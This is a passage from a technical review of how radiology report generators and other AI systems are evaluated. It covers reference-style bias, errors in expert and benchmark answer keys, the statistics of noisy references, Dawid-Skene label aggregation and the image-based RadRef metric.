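Hospitals also word the same finding differently. In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) tested how much this affects seven metrics. They took 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals, in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. GPT-4 rewrote each of the 240 reports in the style of MIMIC-CXR, then added a few errors to a copy of the rewrite to simulate a report from an imperfect AI system. Each metric scored the simulated report twice, against the radiologist's original and against the error-free rewrite. The two references were meant to have the same content, so an ideal metric would give the same score both times.

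Six of the seven metrics gave significantly better scores against the rewritten references at all six hospitals. Averaged over the hospitals, BLEU rose from 0.20 to 0.71 and RadGraph F1 from 0.42 to 0.68. The exception was FineRadScore, which uses GPT-4 to identify the lines that need correcting. GPT-4 identified an average of 4.29 such lines against the original references and 4.05 against the rewritten ones.

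These gaps overstate the effect of style. Banerjee and colleagues had told GPT-4 to change a few lines and keep the rest exactly the same, so the test report was nearly a copy of the rewritten reference. A real system that shared a hospital's style would share fewer whole sentences. FineRadScore may also have benefited because GPT-4 wrote the reports it was grading.

The researchers also had a physician and a radiology resident count the errors, and compared the metrics' rankings with the rankings from those counts. Against the original references, FineRadScore's correlation with the human counts ranged from 0.34 to 0.60, depending on the hospital. Against the rewritten references, it was higher at five of the six hospitals. Every other metric had a negative correlation for at least one hospital with either set of references. With 40 reports per hospital, many of these values are consistent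 with no correlation, but BLEU's −0.48 for the Australian reports is too large to dismiss as chance.

In one Australian case, the test report had six errors but a fairly high BLEU score of 0.42, because most of the errors changed only a word or two, such as "left" to "right". In another, the test report had one error but scored 0.09, largely because the original was a single sentence and the rewritten report added that there were no other abnormalities.

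Jeong and colleagues avoided the near-copy problem by scoring reports written by real models. They had OpenAI's o3 rewrite the references in up to 12 ways, for example by condensing the normal findings or using different terms. Radiologists compared 480 of the rewritten reports with the originals and found that only six differed in a way that could change treatment.

The rewriting still changed which model came first. On MIMIC-CXR with the original references, the model Libra scored significantly higher than CheXOne under RadCliQ, a metric that combines several others. Libra was significantly ahead in only two of the 12 rewritten versions, tied in four and significantly behind in six. Vocabulary explains some of these shifts. MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal" in 59.6% of its reports on one test set, while MedGemma used it in 0.7% and tended to describe the heart and the mediastinum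 (the space between the lungs) separately. When the rewritten references used the combined term, MedVersa's score rose and MedGemma's fell.

Metrics that use a language model were less sensitive, but still affected. In one case, a system missed an old scar in the lung but correctly reported that the lining of the lungs was normal. GREEN gave the report 0.833. When the reference summarized the normal findings more briefly, GREEN no longer detected the match and gave the same report 0. CRIMSON, which ignores normal findings, was the most stable metric overall.

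Jeong and colleagues add that a hospital might reasonably want a system to follow its conventions. In that case, references in the local style are the right ones to use. But a score that mixes style with accuracy is a poor guide to which system reads X-rays better.

### Hospital summaries and house adverts

Summaries of hospital stays have the same problem. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams et al., 2022) used the section of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay as the reference, and the notes written before discharge as the source. Each stay had 29 notes on average, but only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests named in the references appeared in the notes.

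The rest may still have been true. In one reference, a patient received two cough medicines that don't appear in the matching notes. The doctor who wrote the summary presumably knew about them from treating the patient or from records missing from the dataset. In another, a chest tube "was removed without complications". The notes confirm the removal but not the absence of complications, so "without complications" may be a fact about this patient or just a stock phrase.

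When Adams and colleagues trained a summarizer on the original references, 36.8% of the medical entities it named had no support in the notes. A clinician who compared ten of its summaries with the notes rated their consistency at 1.5 out of 5.

Later work found a similar problem outside medicine. In *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text*, Hashem, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models to write house adverts from a database of facts about each property. The human-written adverts contained selling points that were not in the database. The researchers' model scored 63.6 on an automatic test of consistency with the database, compared with 49.5 for an earlier model, JointGT. But JointGT scored higher on all three measures of overlap with the human-written adverts, including BLEU (3.6 against 2.5). On a second dataset, made from Wikipedia, the more faithful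 model had slightly lower BLEU than JointGT but higher ROUGE-L, so greater faithfulness does not always lower overlap scores.

### Remedies and their costs

Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to remove comparisons, mentions of phone calls and other unsupported text from the references. For example, it changed "New large right pneumothorax" to "Large right pneumothorax". But 30.5% of the cleaned reports still mentioned an earlier study, partly because a safeguard cancelled any edit that changed a sentence's clinical labels. Without the safeguard, cleaning changed the labels of some sentences. One of their examples of successful cleaning still ends with "slightly improved lung volumes", which implies an earlier film.

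Training on cleaned reports reduced the share of generated reports with unsupported content from 32.2% to 18.5% and slightly raised accuracy on the five most common conditions. But Li, Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained without comparisons can't describe a real change even when it has an earlier film. Developers also have to retrain the model.

Li, Liu and colleagues instead adjust the model while it writes. They take pairs of reports that differ only in their mentions of the past, measure how the model's internal activations differ between the two, and use that difference to steer the model away from such language. On MIMIC-CXR, this lowered a classifier's score for unsupported mentions of the past from 0.237 to 0.189. The operator can switch the adjustment off when an earlier film is available. The method worked less well on a model with a different design. It also doesn't change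 the reference reports, so a grader who expects "unchanged from prior" will still mark its absence as an omission.

A developer can discard poor references. Adams and colleagues note that this works for large news collections, where one filter kept 92% of the examples in one dataset and 99% in another. Hospital summaries are scarcer and less well supported. Filtering them halved the rate of unsupported entities in the generated summaries to 18.4%, but the generated summaries became less fluent and covered slightly fewer of the supported facts in the references.

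Adams and colleagues therefore trained a model to rewrite unsupported sentences using the notes. Summarizers trained on the rewritten references had between 3.8% and 5.6% unsupported entities, and they covered more of the supported facts than before. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because it selects rewrites by their similarity to the notes, which is related to what the figures measure. The clinician's ratings are more independent. Consistency rose to 3.5, compared with 3.2 for filtering, but coherence fell from 3.5 with the original references to 2.7, perhaps because the method rewrites each sentence separately. These ratings come from one clinician, who rated only ten summaries from each system.

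Rewriting can also remove true information. In the cough medicine example, the new sentence omits the medicines and mentions a breathing machine that the notes do record. The reference is now fairer to a system that has only the notes, but it is a less complete record of what happened to the patient.

Jeong and colleagues recommend a different use of rewriting, in which developers score each system against several equivalent references and report how much the results vary. This shows whether a ranking depends on style, but it can't add findings the radiologist left out. Their method is designed to reject rewrites that add clinical information, such as a measurement missing from the original.

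Giving the system the earlier films lets it make honest comparisons with them. When Kang and colleagues provided context in both training and testing, MedGemma's F1 for impressions rose from 52.7 to 57.1. But a smaller model, CheXagent-3B, did worse with the longer input. Its F1 fell from 54.3 to 46.0, and it often wrote a single word, such as "Pneumothorax", instead of a numbered list of conclusions. Because of computing limits, no model received more than two earlier studies, though the radiologist might have looked at more.

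Context can also prompt new unsupported statements. When Nguyen and colleagues gave their system the reason for the scan, the share of reports with unsupported content rose from 12.8% to 18.5%. Some of the doctors' notes mention earlier studies, and the system apparently repeated these mentions as though it had seen the films. It also learned to copy words from the note, which made its reports more similar to references that contained wording copied from the note.

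**Structured references.** A form with a separate entry for each structure removes much of the variation in style and can distinguish "normal" from "not assessed". *templar* (2026), a method for designing report templates, includes this distinction in its criteria for judging a template, so that structures the radiologist did not assess aren't recorded as normal. The form works best if the radiologist fills it in while looking at the scan, because software that converts an old report can't tell whether the radiologist examined a structure that the report doesn't mention.

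Converting reports to templates also loses information. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), radiology residents checked reports that a language model had converted. They found invented content in only 5 of 513 X-ray reports and 6 of 407 CT reports. But among the 50 lowest-scoring reports of each type, incomplete transcription was the main error in 31 X-ray and 32 CT reports. In those cases, the structured reference covers even less than the original report.

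The easiest remedy is to tell graders to ignore stock phrases, because this leaves the references and the system unchanged. CRIMSON's stability suggests that ignoring normal findings removes much of the effect of style. Human graders need the same instruction. Banerjee and colleagues gave their physicians a list of error categories that includes omitting a comparison that describes a change, which would penalize a system for not describing an earlier film it had never seen.

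But a grader who ignores comparisons will also overlook dangerous ones. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that a false "stable" can delay treatment and a false "worsening" can lead to an unnecessary procedure. A grader can leave comparisons out of the main score and count them separately, as Kang and colleagues did with their word list. If the system received no earlier film or report, any comparison it makes is unsupported, and the grader can tell without a reference. If it did receive one, someone has to check the comparison against both films.

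## Errors in references written by experts

A reference can be wrong as well as incomplete. A radiologist's report is one person's assessment of the patient and has an error rate, although graders usually treat that rate as zero. Researchers can study these errors by comparing labels taken from X-ray reports with labels that radiologists assign by looking at the X-rays themselves.

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared labels for X-ray images with labels for the matching reports in 500 studies from CheXpert. Five radiologists labelled each image without seeing the report or the patient's history, and their majority vote set the label. One radiologist labelled the impression section of each report without seeing the image. A radiologist with access to both then looked for the causes of the disagreements.

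One report left out an effusion by mistake. Another, from intensive care, did not mention an enlarged heart, because radiologists reading a series of films there often leave it out unless it has changed. A third contained the phrase "possible small right pleural effusion", but the radiologists who saw only the image had marked effusion as absent. On review, the effusion was borderline.

The missed effusion was a slip that a second radiologist would probably not repeat. The heart was left out from habit, so other radiologists in the same situation would omit it too. Careful radiologists can disagree about the borderline effusion because the image is ambiguous.

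### Report labels and image labels

Jain and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two sets of labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Two readers who each mark a random 10% of films as positive agree on 82% of them, but their kappa is 0.

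Kappa between the report labels and the image labels was 0.51 to 0.61 for pleural effusion and 0.29 to 0.34 for an enlarged heart, depending on how the researchers counted uncertain labels. In 101 of the 500 studies, the image label was positive for an enlarged heart and the report label was negative. For effusion, the main disagreement was the reverse, with 65 studies positive only in the report. Radiologists who had seen earlier films wrote of a "trace residual" effusion that readers of the single image considered too small to count.

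Part of the disagreement came from the study's design. The radiologist who labelled the reports saw only the impression section, and some findings appear only in the findings section. The instructions were also to mark the most specific condition and leave the broader one blank, so a report of edema did not count as lung opacity.

Jain and colleagues then trained a language model, VisualCheXbert, to predict from a report what a radiologist would see in the image. The training labels came from a vision model run on the X-rays. VisualCheXbert's labels agreed with the image labels better than the radiologist's reading of the reports did, by 0.12 to 0.21 in average F1. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from consistent habits or labelling conventions, which a model can learn to correct for, rather than from random slips, which it cannot predict.

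In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) removed one weakness of that comparison by having the same two consultant radiologists label 650 X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals and, separately, the matching reports. A senior radiologist resolved their disagreements about the images. Across 12 conditions, the reports were negative for 469 of the 794 findings that the radiologists had marked on the images (59%). Conversely, the image labels were negative for 245 of the 618 findings in the reports (40%).

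Neither set of labels is the ground truth. The two radiologists agreed closely when labelling reports, with kappas from 0.80 to 0.94, but their kappa for atelectasis on the images was only 0.15. The high kappas show that the reports were easy to read, but are little evidence that the reports were correct. For consolidation, the radiologists' kappa on the reports was 0.94, but the kappa between the report and image labels was only about 0.22. Telling consolidation from other kinds of lung opacity often depends on the patient's history, which the image readers did not have.

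Reports can also explicitly deny a finding that experts see in the image. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026) compares reports of knee MRI scans with experts' labels of the images. The experts marked an effusion in 35 studies, and in 13 of these the report stated that there was none. Since a healthy knee contains a little fluid, many of these conflicts may reflect different thresholds for what counts as an effusion rather than oversights. The threshold seems fairly consistent, however. For the effusions that the report labels missed, an image-reading model ranked the study with the effusion above one without in 93% of pairs, compared with 67% for the report labels.

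Software adds further errors when it converts reports to labels. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows a report containing the sentence "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", which an automatic labeller recorded as pneumonia. For *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026), radiologists judged 100 cases where the labels supplied with CT-RATE differed from those GPT-5.4 extracted. They accepted only GPT-5.4's label in 72 cases, only the original label in 25, and both in three. Better software can correct these labels but not errors in the reports themselves.

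### Cases that experts cannot settle

Calculating an error rate requires a known right answer for each case. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) reports how often five radiologists agreed about the CheXpert test images. All five said atelectasis was present in 32 images and absent in 200, and they were split on the other 268. Jain and colleagues counted 153 images as positive by majority vote, so the vote was unanimous for only about a fifth of the positives. A different panel could have labeled many of the others negative.

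In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists' agreement was notably low for airspace opacity, with a kappa of 0.484. Even this figure overstates their agreement, because it compares each radiologist with a majority that included that radiologist's own vote.

### Audits of answer keys

Audits have found many errors in the answer keys people write for short-answer questions, even though these keys don't leave out findings or follow a house style.

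SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced it to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They first removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI use, which left 1,218. They then compared each reference answer with the cited web pages and with the answers of several models that could search the web. They removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and another 44 whose numerical answers differed by more than 5% between sources.

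Together these make up 12% of the 1,218 questions, but that is not SimpleQA's error rate. An ambiguous question need not have a wrong answer in the key, and the researchers corrected some wrong answers instead of removing the questions. They had also preferred questions that three leading models all got wrong, and such questions are more likely than others to have a wrong answer in the key.

Some of the remaining errors came from false precision. The key gives Lilongwe's longitude as 33.7738 degrees, but the revised version accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. Adding such ranges, without removing any questions, raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.

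Humanity's Last Exam is a harder set of 2,500 questions, and its creators selected more strongly for difficulty. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that leading models would fail. About 13,000 succeeded and went to human reviewers. Suppose that 5% of the attempts had a wrong answer key (an invented figure) and that no model ever gave the wrong answer in the key. All 3,500 of those questions would reach the reviewers and make up 27% of the 13,000. Selecting questions that models fail therefore also selects questions with wrong keys, which the human reviewers have to remove.

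The reviewers evidently missed many errors. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology questions against the published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, and that the original experts had spent only a few minutes on each question. The organizers then checked biology, chemistry and health questions themselves. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports expert disagreement of about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how errors were counted.

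*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) audited the whole set. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and internal reviewers made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. For the remaining 689, they could not establish whether the question and answer were valid. One question with a wrong key describes a small model that drafts text and a large model that accepts or rejects each word, and asks for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The theoretical rate is exactly 1, but the key was "less than 1", on the grounds that calculations differ slightly between computer chips.

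Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, so fewer errors than that affect scores. Results from Zhai and colleagues allow a better estimate of their effect. The team tested seven models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, and separately on those where the question or answer had changed.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
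|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

If only the changed questions affect the total, their share of the set is a model's overall gain divided by its gain on those questions. This calculation gives 26% for five of the seven models. The 26% includes questions with faulty notation as well as those with wrong answers, but excludes any errors among the 689 unresolved questions.

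The overall order of the models did not change, except that a tie broke. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Gemini 3 Pro's overall lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9, so the faulty questions had favored Gemini. Gemini may have made more of the same mistakes as the question writers, or been trained on the published answers.

Wrong keys also make an honest system look overconfident. If a model's stated confidence is 80% and it is right 80% of the time, but 18% of the keys are wrong, it will score only about 66%. Zhai and colleagues measured this mismatch between confidence and accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's mismatch fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections.

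Audits that use models to find suspect answers are likely to miss mistakes that the models share with the answer key, because nobody checks the items that the software doesn't flag. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) uses an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and has five workers check each one. A label counts as an error if fewer than three workers support it, and the paper records whether most workers chose another label, both labels or neither, or whether there was no majority. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) uses four language models to flag items in fact-checking tests, and people separate the wrong labels from the ambiguous cases. Both methods can distinguish mistakes from ambiguities among the items they flag.

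### What errors do to a score

Consider a yes/no finding such as pleural effusion. Let $a$ be the share of cases that the system gets right and $e$ the share that the reference gets wrong, and suppose that their errors are independent. The system and the reference agree if both are right or if both are wrong, because with only two possible answers two wrong answers must match. So

$$\text{measured agreement} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

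If 10% of the reference answers are wrong ($e = 0.10$), a system that is right 97% of the time scores $0.97 \times 0.90 + 0.03 \times 0.10$, or 87.6%. A perfect system scores 90%. A system that copies the reference, errors included, is right 90% of the time but scores 100%.

For questions with many possible answers, two wrong answers rarely match, so the second term almost disappears and the score is about $a(1-e)$.

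Rearranging the yes/no formula gives $e + a(1-2e)$. With $e = 0.10$, each point of true accuracy adds only 0.8 points to the score. Two systems with true accuracies of 97% and 90%, both with errors independent of the reference, score 87.6% and 82.0%. The better system still leads on average, but the gap falls from 7 points to 5.6. If the two systems' errors are also independent of each other, detecting the gap with the same confidence takes about 1.6 times as many X-rays. A larger test set can therefore compensate for random errors in the reference. If $e$ is known, a grader can recover the true accuracy by subtracting $e$ from the score and dividing by $1-2e$.

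None of this works if the system and the reference make the same errors. Let $j$ be the share of cases where both are wrong. Then both are right in a share $a - e + j$, and

$$\text{measured agreement} = a - e + 2j$$

Every shared error counts twice in the system's favor, because it turns a disagreement into an agreement and leaves one more case in which both are right. A less accurate system scores higher than a more accurate one when its advantage in $j$ is more than half its deficit in $a$. In the example above, the system that is right 97% of the time has a $j$ of 0.003. One that is right 90% of the time scores higher if its $j$ is above 0.038, so it needs to reproduce only about four in ten of the reference's errors. A larger test set only measures the wrong order more precisely.

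The formula also implies that a system can score above $1-e$ only if more than half of its errors are also in the reference. So if the reference is wrong in 10% of cases, a score of 95% is a reason for suspicion.

Errors can coincide without any copying, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose that 10% of patients have an effusion. The reference misses half of these effusions, the system misses 30% of them, and neither reports an effusion that isn't there. Then $a$ is 0.97 and $e$ is 0.05. If the errors were independent across all patients, the score would be 92.3%. But all the errors occur among the 10% of patients who have an effusion, so even if the misses are unrelated within that group, $j$ is 0.015 and the score is 95%.

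Rankings of real models depend on the choice of reference. Fytas and colleagues scored image-reading models by how often each ranked a positive X-ray above a negative one. For atelectasis, the model that came first against the report labels came ninth against the image labels. For consolidation, the best model against the image labels came 13th against the report labels. The two rankings were nearly the same for effusion, where the two sets of labels agreed best.

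These reversals don't prove that the models learned the reports' errors. Fytas and colleagues had trained many of them on labels extracted from reports, yet the models' average score for consolidation was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. If the models had mainly copied reporting habits, they should have scored higher against the report labels. They seem to have learned a good deal about what is visible in the images despite the noise in their training labels. Some of the changes in rank may also be due to chance, because several of the best models had similar scores.

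### Combining several experts

If three experts each make independent errors in 10% of cases, their majority vote is wrong in 2.8% of cases, and with five experts this falls to 0.9%. Against the three-expert vote, the system that is right 97% of the time scores 94.4%, and one that copies an expert outside the vote scores 87.8%, so the more accurate system ranks higher again.

A majority vote gives every expert the same weight, although some are more careful than others. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the experts' error rates and the true answers together, without an answer key.

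1. Give each case a starting probability that the finding is present, such as the share of experts who said yes.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct and estimate how common the finding is. Estimate each expert's sensitivity (the chance of saying yes when the finding is present) and specificity (the chance of saying no when it is absent).
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability for each case, giving more weight to the more reliable experts.
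4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, let $\pi$ be the estimated share of patients with the finding. For each case, multiply together the chances of the experts' actual votes if the finding is present, and call the result $L_1$. Do the same on the assumption that it is absent, and call that $L_0$. Then

$$\Pr(\text{present} \mid \text{votes}) = \frac{\pi L_1}{\pi L_1 + (1-\pi) L_0}$$

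Suppose that $\pi$ is 0.2. Expert A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, while B and C each have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.80. A says yes, and B and C say no. Then $L_1 = 0.90 \times 0.40 \times 0.40 = 0.144$ and $L_0 = 0.02 \times 0.80 \times 0.80 = 0.0128$, so the probability that the finding is present is 74%, even though the majority voted no.

The method generally needs at least three experts. Two experts' votes can combine in four ways, and the frequencies of those combinations provide three independent numbers, but the method has to estimate five quantities (how common the finding is, and two rates for each expert). With three experts, there are seven numbers and seven quantities. Fytas and colleagues tried the method with only two radiologists, and its labels agreed poorly with the senior radiologist's decisions on atelectasis (a kappa of 0.23).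 Marking the finding present if either radiologist had seen it gave a kappa of about 0.90. That rule might do worse elsewhere, since it depends on the senior radiologist usually siding with whoever marked the finding.

The method also handles ambiguous cases poorly, because it assumes that every case has a definite answer and that each vote is separate evidence about it. Suppose that half of patients have a finding, and that ten experts, each with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, vote six to four that it is present in one patient. The method gives a 94% probability that the finding is present, which is far too high if the experts split because the film is unclear.

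The assumption of independent errors matters most. Suppose each expert is wrong 10% of the time, 4% because of a habit all experts share and 6% because of random slips. A vote of three experts removes most of the slips but is still wrong in about 5% of cases, and adding more experts cannot bring this below 4%. A system whose only errors come from the shared habit is right 96% of the time and scores 99% against the vote, while a system that is right 97% of the time but errs independently of the experts scores 92.3%.

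Dawid and Skene's method cannot correct this either, because it estimates experts' errors only from their disagreements. If two of three experts trained together and make the same mistakes, the method counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy and may give less weight to the third expert, who is right. If all three make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to reveal it. If three radiologists had read each of Lim and colleagues' X-rays and all had left out the fluid around the heart that CT showed, the method would have estimated that no patient had it.

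## Checking a report against the image

To detect a finding that every radiologist leaves out, a grader can have a second model check the machine's report against the X-ray. This needs no human reference, so a hospital can run the check as soon as the machine has written its report. But the grade depends on how well the second model reads X-rays.

RadRef, the metric from Schwartz and colleagues, works this way. Its inputs are the X-ray, the machine's report and the doctor's reason for the scan.

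### How RadRef scores a report

RadRef uses a fixed list of 69 findings. For each one, the medical model MedGemma-27B answers two opposite questions, such as "Is pleural effusion present in the chest X-ray?" and "Is the chest X-ray free of pleural effusion?" Let $p$ be the probability it gives to "yes" when asked if the finding is present, and $a$ the probability when asked if the chest is free of it. Its belief that the finding is present is

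$$I = \frac{p + (1 - a)}{2}$$

Asking both questions guards against a model's tendency to say yes. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for both, the belief is 0.5, which represents complete uncertainty.

A smaller model, RadVLM-7B, also writes five descriptions of the X-ray without being asked about any particular finding. If the share of descriptions that mention a finding is higher than $I$, RadRef uses that share instead. A finding that appears in four of the five descriptions therefore has a belief of at least 0.8.

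Separately, GPT-4o-mini reads the machine's report and marks each finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned. "Possible effusion" counts as an assertion, and "lungs are clear" counts as a denial of everything it rules out.

RadRef then compares the report with the beliefs using the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts based on squared error. An assertion counts as a forecast of 1, a denial as 0 and silence as 1/2. If the finding is present with probability $I$, the expected squared error is $1 - I$ for an assertion, $I$ for a denial and 1/4 for silence. A report's score on each finding is its improvement over silence:

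$$s = \begin{cases} I - \tfrac{3}{4} & \text{if the report asserts the finding} \\ \tfrac{1}{4} - I & \text{if the report denies it} \\ 0 & \text{if the report does not mention it} \end{cases}$$

An assertion gains points only if the belief is above 3/4, and a denial gains points only if the belief is below 1/4. Between those values, silence scores best. A report can gain at most 0.25 on a finding but lose up to 0.75.

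Schwartz and colleagues work through the case of a patient with fever and worsening breathlessness. The radiologist's report raised concern about a pleural effusion. MAIRA-2's report did not mention one, but described a widened mediastinum. Both reports ruled out a pneumothorax.

| Finding | Belief | Radiologist's report | MAIRA-2's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.80 | Asserted, +0.05 | Unmentioned, 0 |
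| Widened mediastinum | 0.36 | Unmentioned, 0 | Asserted, −0.39 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.02 | Denied, +0.23 | Denied, +0.23 |

RadRef multiplies each of these scores by three factors. The first is relevance to the reason for the scan, which ranges from 1 for a finding the doctor asked about to 0.01 for an unrelated one. The second is the model's confidence, $|2I - 1|$, or the share of descriptions that mention the finding if that is higher. The third is $\sqrt{|I - 1/2|}$, which further reduces the effect of uncertain beliefs. For the effusion, with a relevance of 1 and a confidence of 0.6, the result is 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.05, or about 0.016. For the pneumothorax, it is 0.96 × 0.69 × 0.23, or about 0.15.

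Finally, RadRef adds up the results and divides by the highest total any report could get on that X-ray, calculated without the square-root factor. A report that leaves out a visible finding therefore misses the credit it could have received for it. In the published example, after this division, the effusion adds 0.01 to the radiologist's score and the widened mediastinum subtracts 0.02 from MAIRA-2's. Over all findings, the radiologist's report scores 0.20 and MAIRA-2's scores 0.04.

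Ruling out a pneumothorax added 0.08 to each report's score, eight times what the radiologist's report gained from the effusion. RadRef gives this credit whether the writer checked for a pneumothorax or wrote "no pneumothorax" out of habit.

In the running example, RadRef would rank the two systems correctly if its beliefs were accurate. System B would earn credit for ten facts and System A for six. The stock phrase "unchanged from prior" would not affect the scores, because RadRef does not score changes over time.

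### Agreement with radiologists

On ReXVal, RadRef gave the higher score to the report with fewer errors 73.1% of the time, compared with 73.9% for GREEN and 76.9% for CRIMSON. For omissions alone, RadRef was right 70.2% of the time, slightly more often than CRIMSON (68.7%) and GREEN (68.5%). With only 50 X-rays, these differences could be due to chance. RadRef's results are respectable given that it never saw the original report, which the ReXVal radiologists used when counting errors. But the figures leave out ties, and RadRef gave both reports the same score in 38% of pairs. If each tie counts as half right, its overall agreement falls from 73.1% to 64.3%.

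The study with two radiologists is a better test because it did not use the original report as the answer key. For each of the 100 X-rays, the radiologists graded the original report and one from MAIRA-2 or LLaVA-Rad, another report-writing model, in random order and without labels. They counted visible findings that a report left out and claims that the X-ray did not support, and ignored stock phrases and comparisons with earlier films.

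This design made it possible to compare the number of omissions in the human and machine reports on each X-ray. Schwartz and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.295 between RadRef and the average of the two radiologists, and 0.386 between the two radiologists.

RadRef did less well at ranking the machine reports. For omissions, it agreed with one radiologist 64.1% of the time and with the other 53.0%, almost the same as BLEU (63.4% and 53.5%). For false findings, it agreed 50.1% and 51.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A variant that counts only assertions with a belief below 1/4 reached 53.4% and 61.7%. CRIMSON, which only compares texts, agreed about 76% of the time. So in this study, checking the image was no better than comparing texts at finding omissions, and was worse at finding false statements.

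The radiologists' counts were unreliable. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if all the variation in error counts came from real differences between reports, was 0.21 for one radiologist and 0.35 for the average of two. Reaching 0.75 would require averaging the counts of about 12 radiologists. This noise makes every metric look worse than it is and hides small differences between metrics. It cannot explain why CRIMSON did so much better on false findings, because every metric was compared with the same counts.

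### Choosing the checking model

RadRef's results depend heavily on the model that reads the X-ray. When Schwartz and colleagues replaced MedGemma-27B with Lingshu-32B, agreement on ReXVal fell from 73.1% to 68.6%. With the smaller MedGemma-4B, it fell to 43.3%, which is within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing.

The scoring rule explains how a poor checker can do so much damage. For findings that a candidate report asserted and the original report denied, MedGemma-4B's average belief that the finding was present was 0.746, and MedGemma-27B's was 0.302. At a belief of 0.746, the rule deducts only 0.004 points for a false assertion but 0.496 for a correct denial.

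RadVLM-7B was the best of the four models at telling present findings from absent ones, but its belief was above 3/4 or below 1/4 for only 6.5% of findings. RadRef could therefore give credit for very little, and agreement was 60.0%.

### Testing whether the checker uses the image

A model can often answer correctly without using the X-ray, because some findings are common and others are rare. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave eight systems 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. A language model that saw only the questions got 55.3% right, a higher score than two of the five models that also saw the X-rays.

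They then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the opposite answer was correct. The four systems that made real use of the image changed only 48% to 60% of their previously correct answers. Wrong labels may explain some of the shortfall, since many labels came from reports.

Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Modalens* on MedGemma-27B, the model RadRef uses. They replaced each X-ray with another, usually of the same patient. The model changed 20.9% of its answers when it had only the image, but 4.3% when it also had the original patient's report. This supports RadRef's choice to ask about the image without showing the report, since a checker that has read the report may repeat it instead of checking the image.

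In one version of the test without the report, MedGemma-27B answered "yes" at least 97.8% of the time to five of the 14 questions, including the one about atelectasis. If it also answers "yes" when asked whether the chest is free of atelectasis, RadRef's belief will be near 0.5 and atelectasis will hardly affect the score, unless the free descriptions mention it. This prevents a confident error, but RadRef then cannot detect a missed atelectasis.

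### Erasing the lesion

Replacing the whole X-ray may change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the finding. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used software to replace only the lesion with plausible tissue, then asked the model whether the finding was present. Because a model might react to signs of editing, they also made a control image by filling in an area of the same shape elsewhere and leaving the lesion intact.

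Their main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap:

$$\text{gap} = \Pr(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - \Pr(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit})$$

"Denied" means the model answered that the finding was absent or referred the case to a person. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of 0, and so does one that denies the finding whenever it detects editing. A model that relies entirely on the lesion has a gap of 1.

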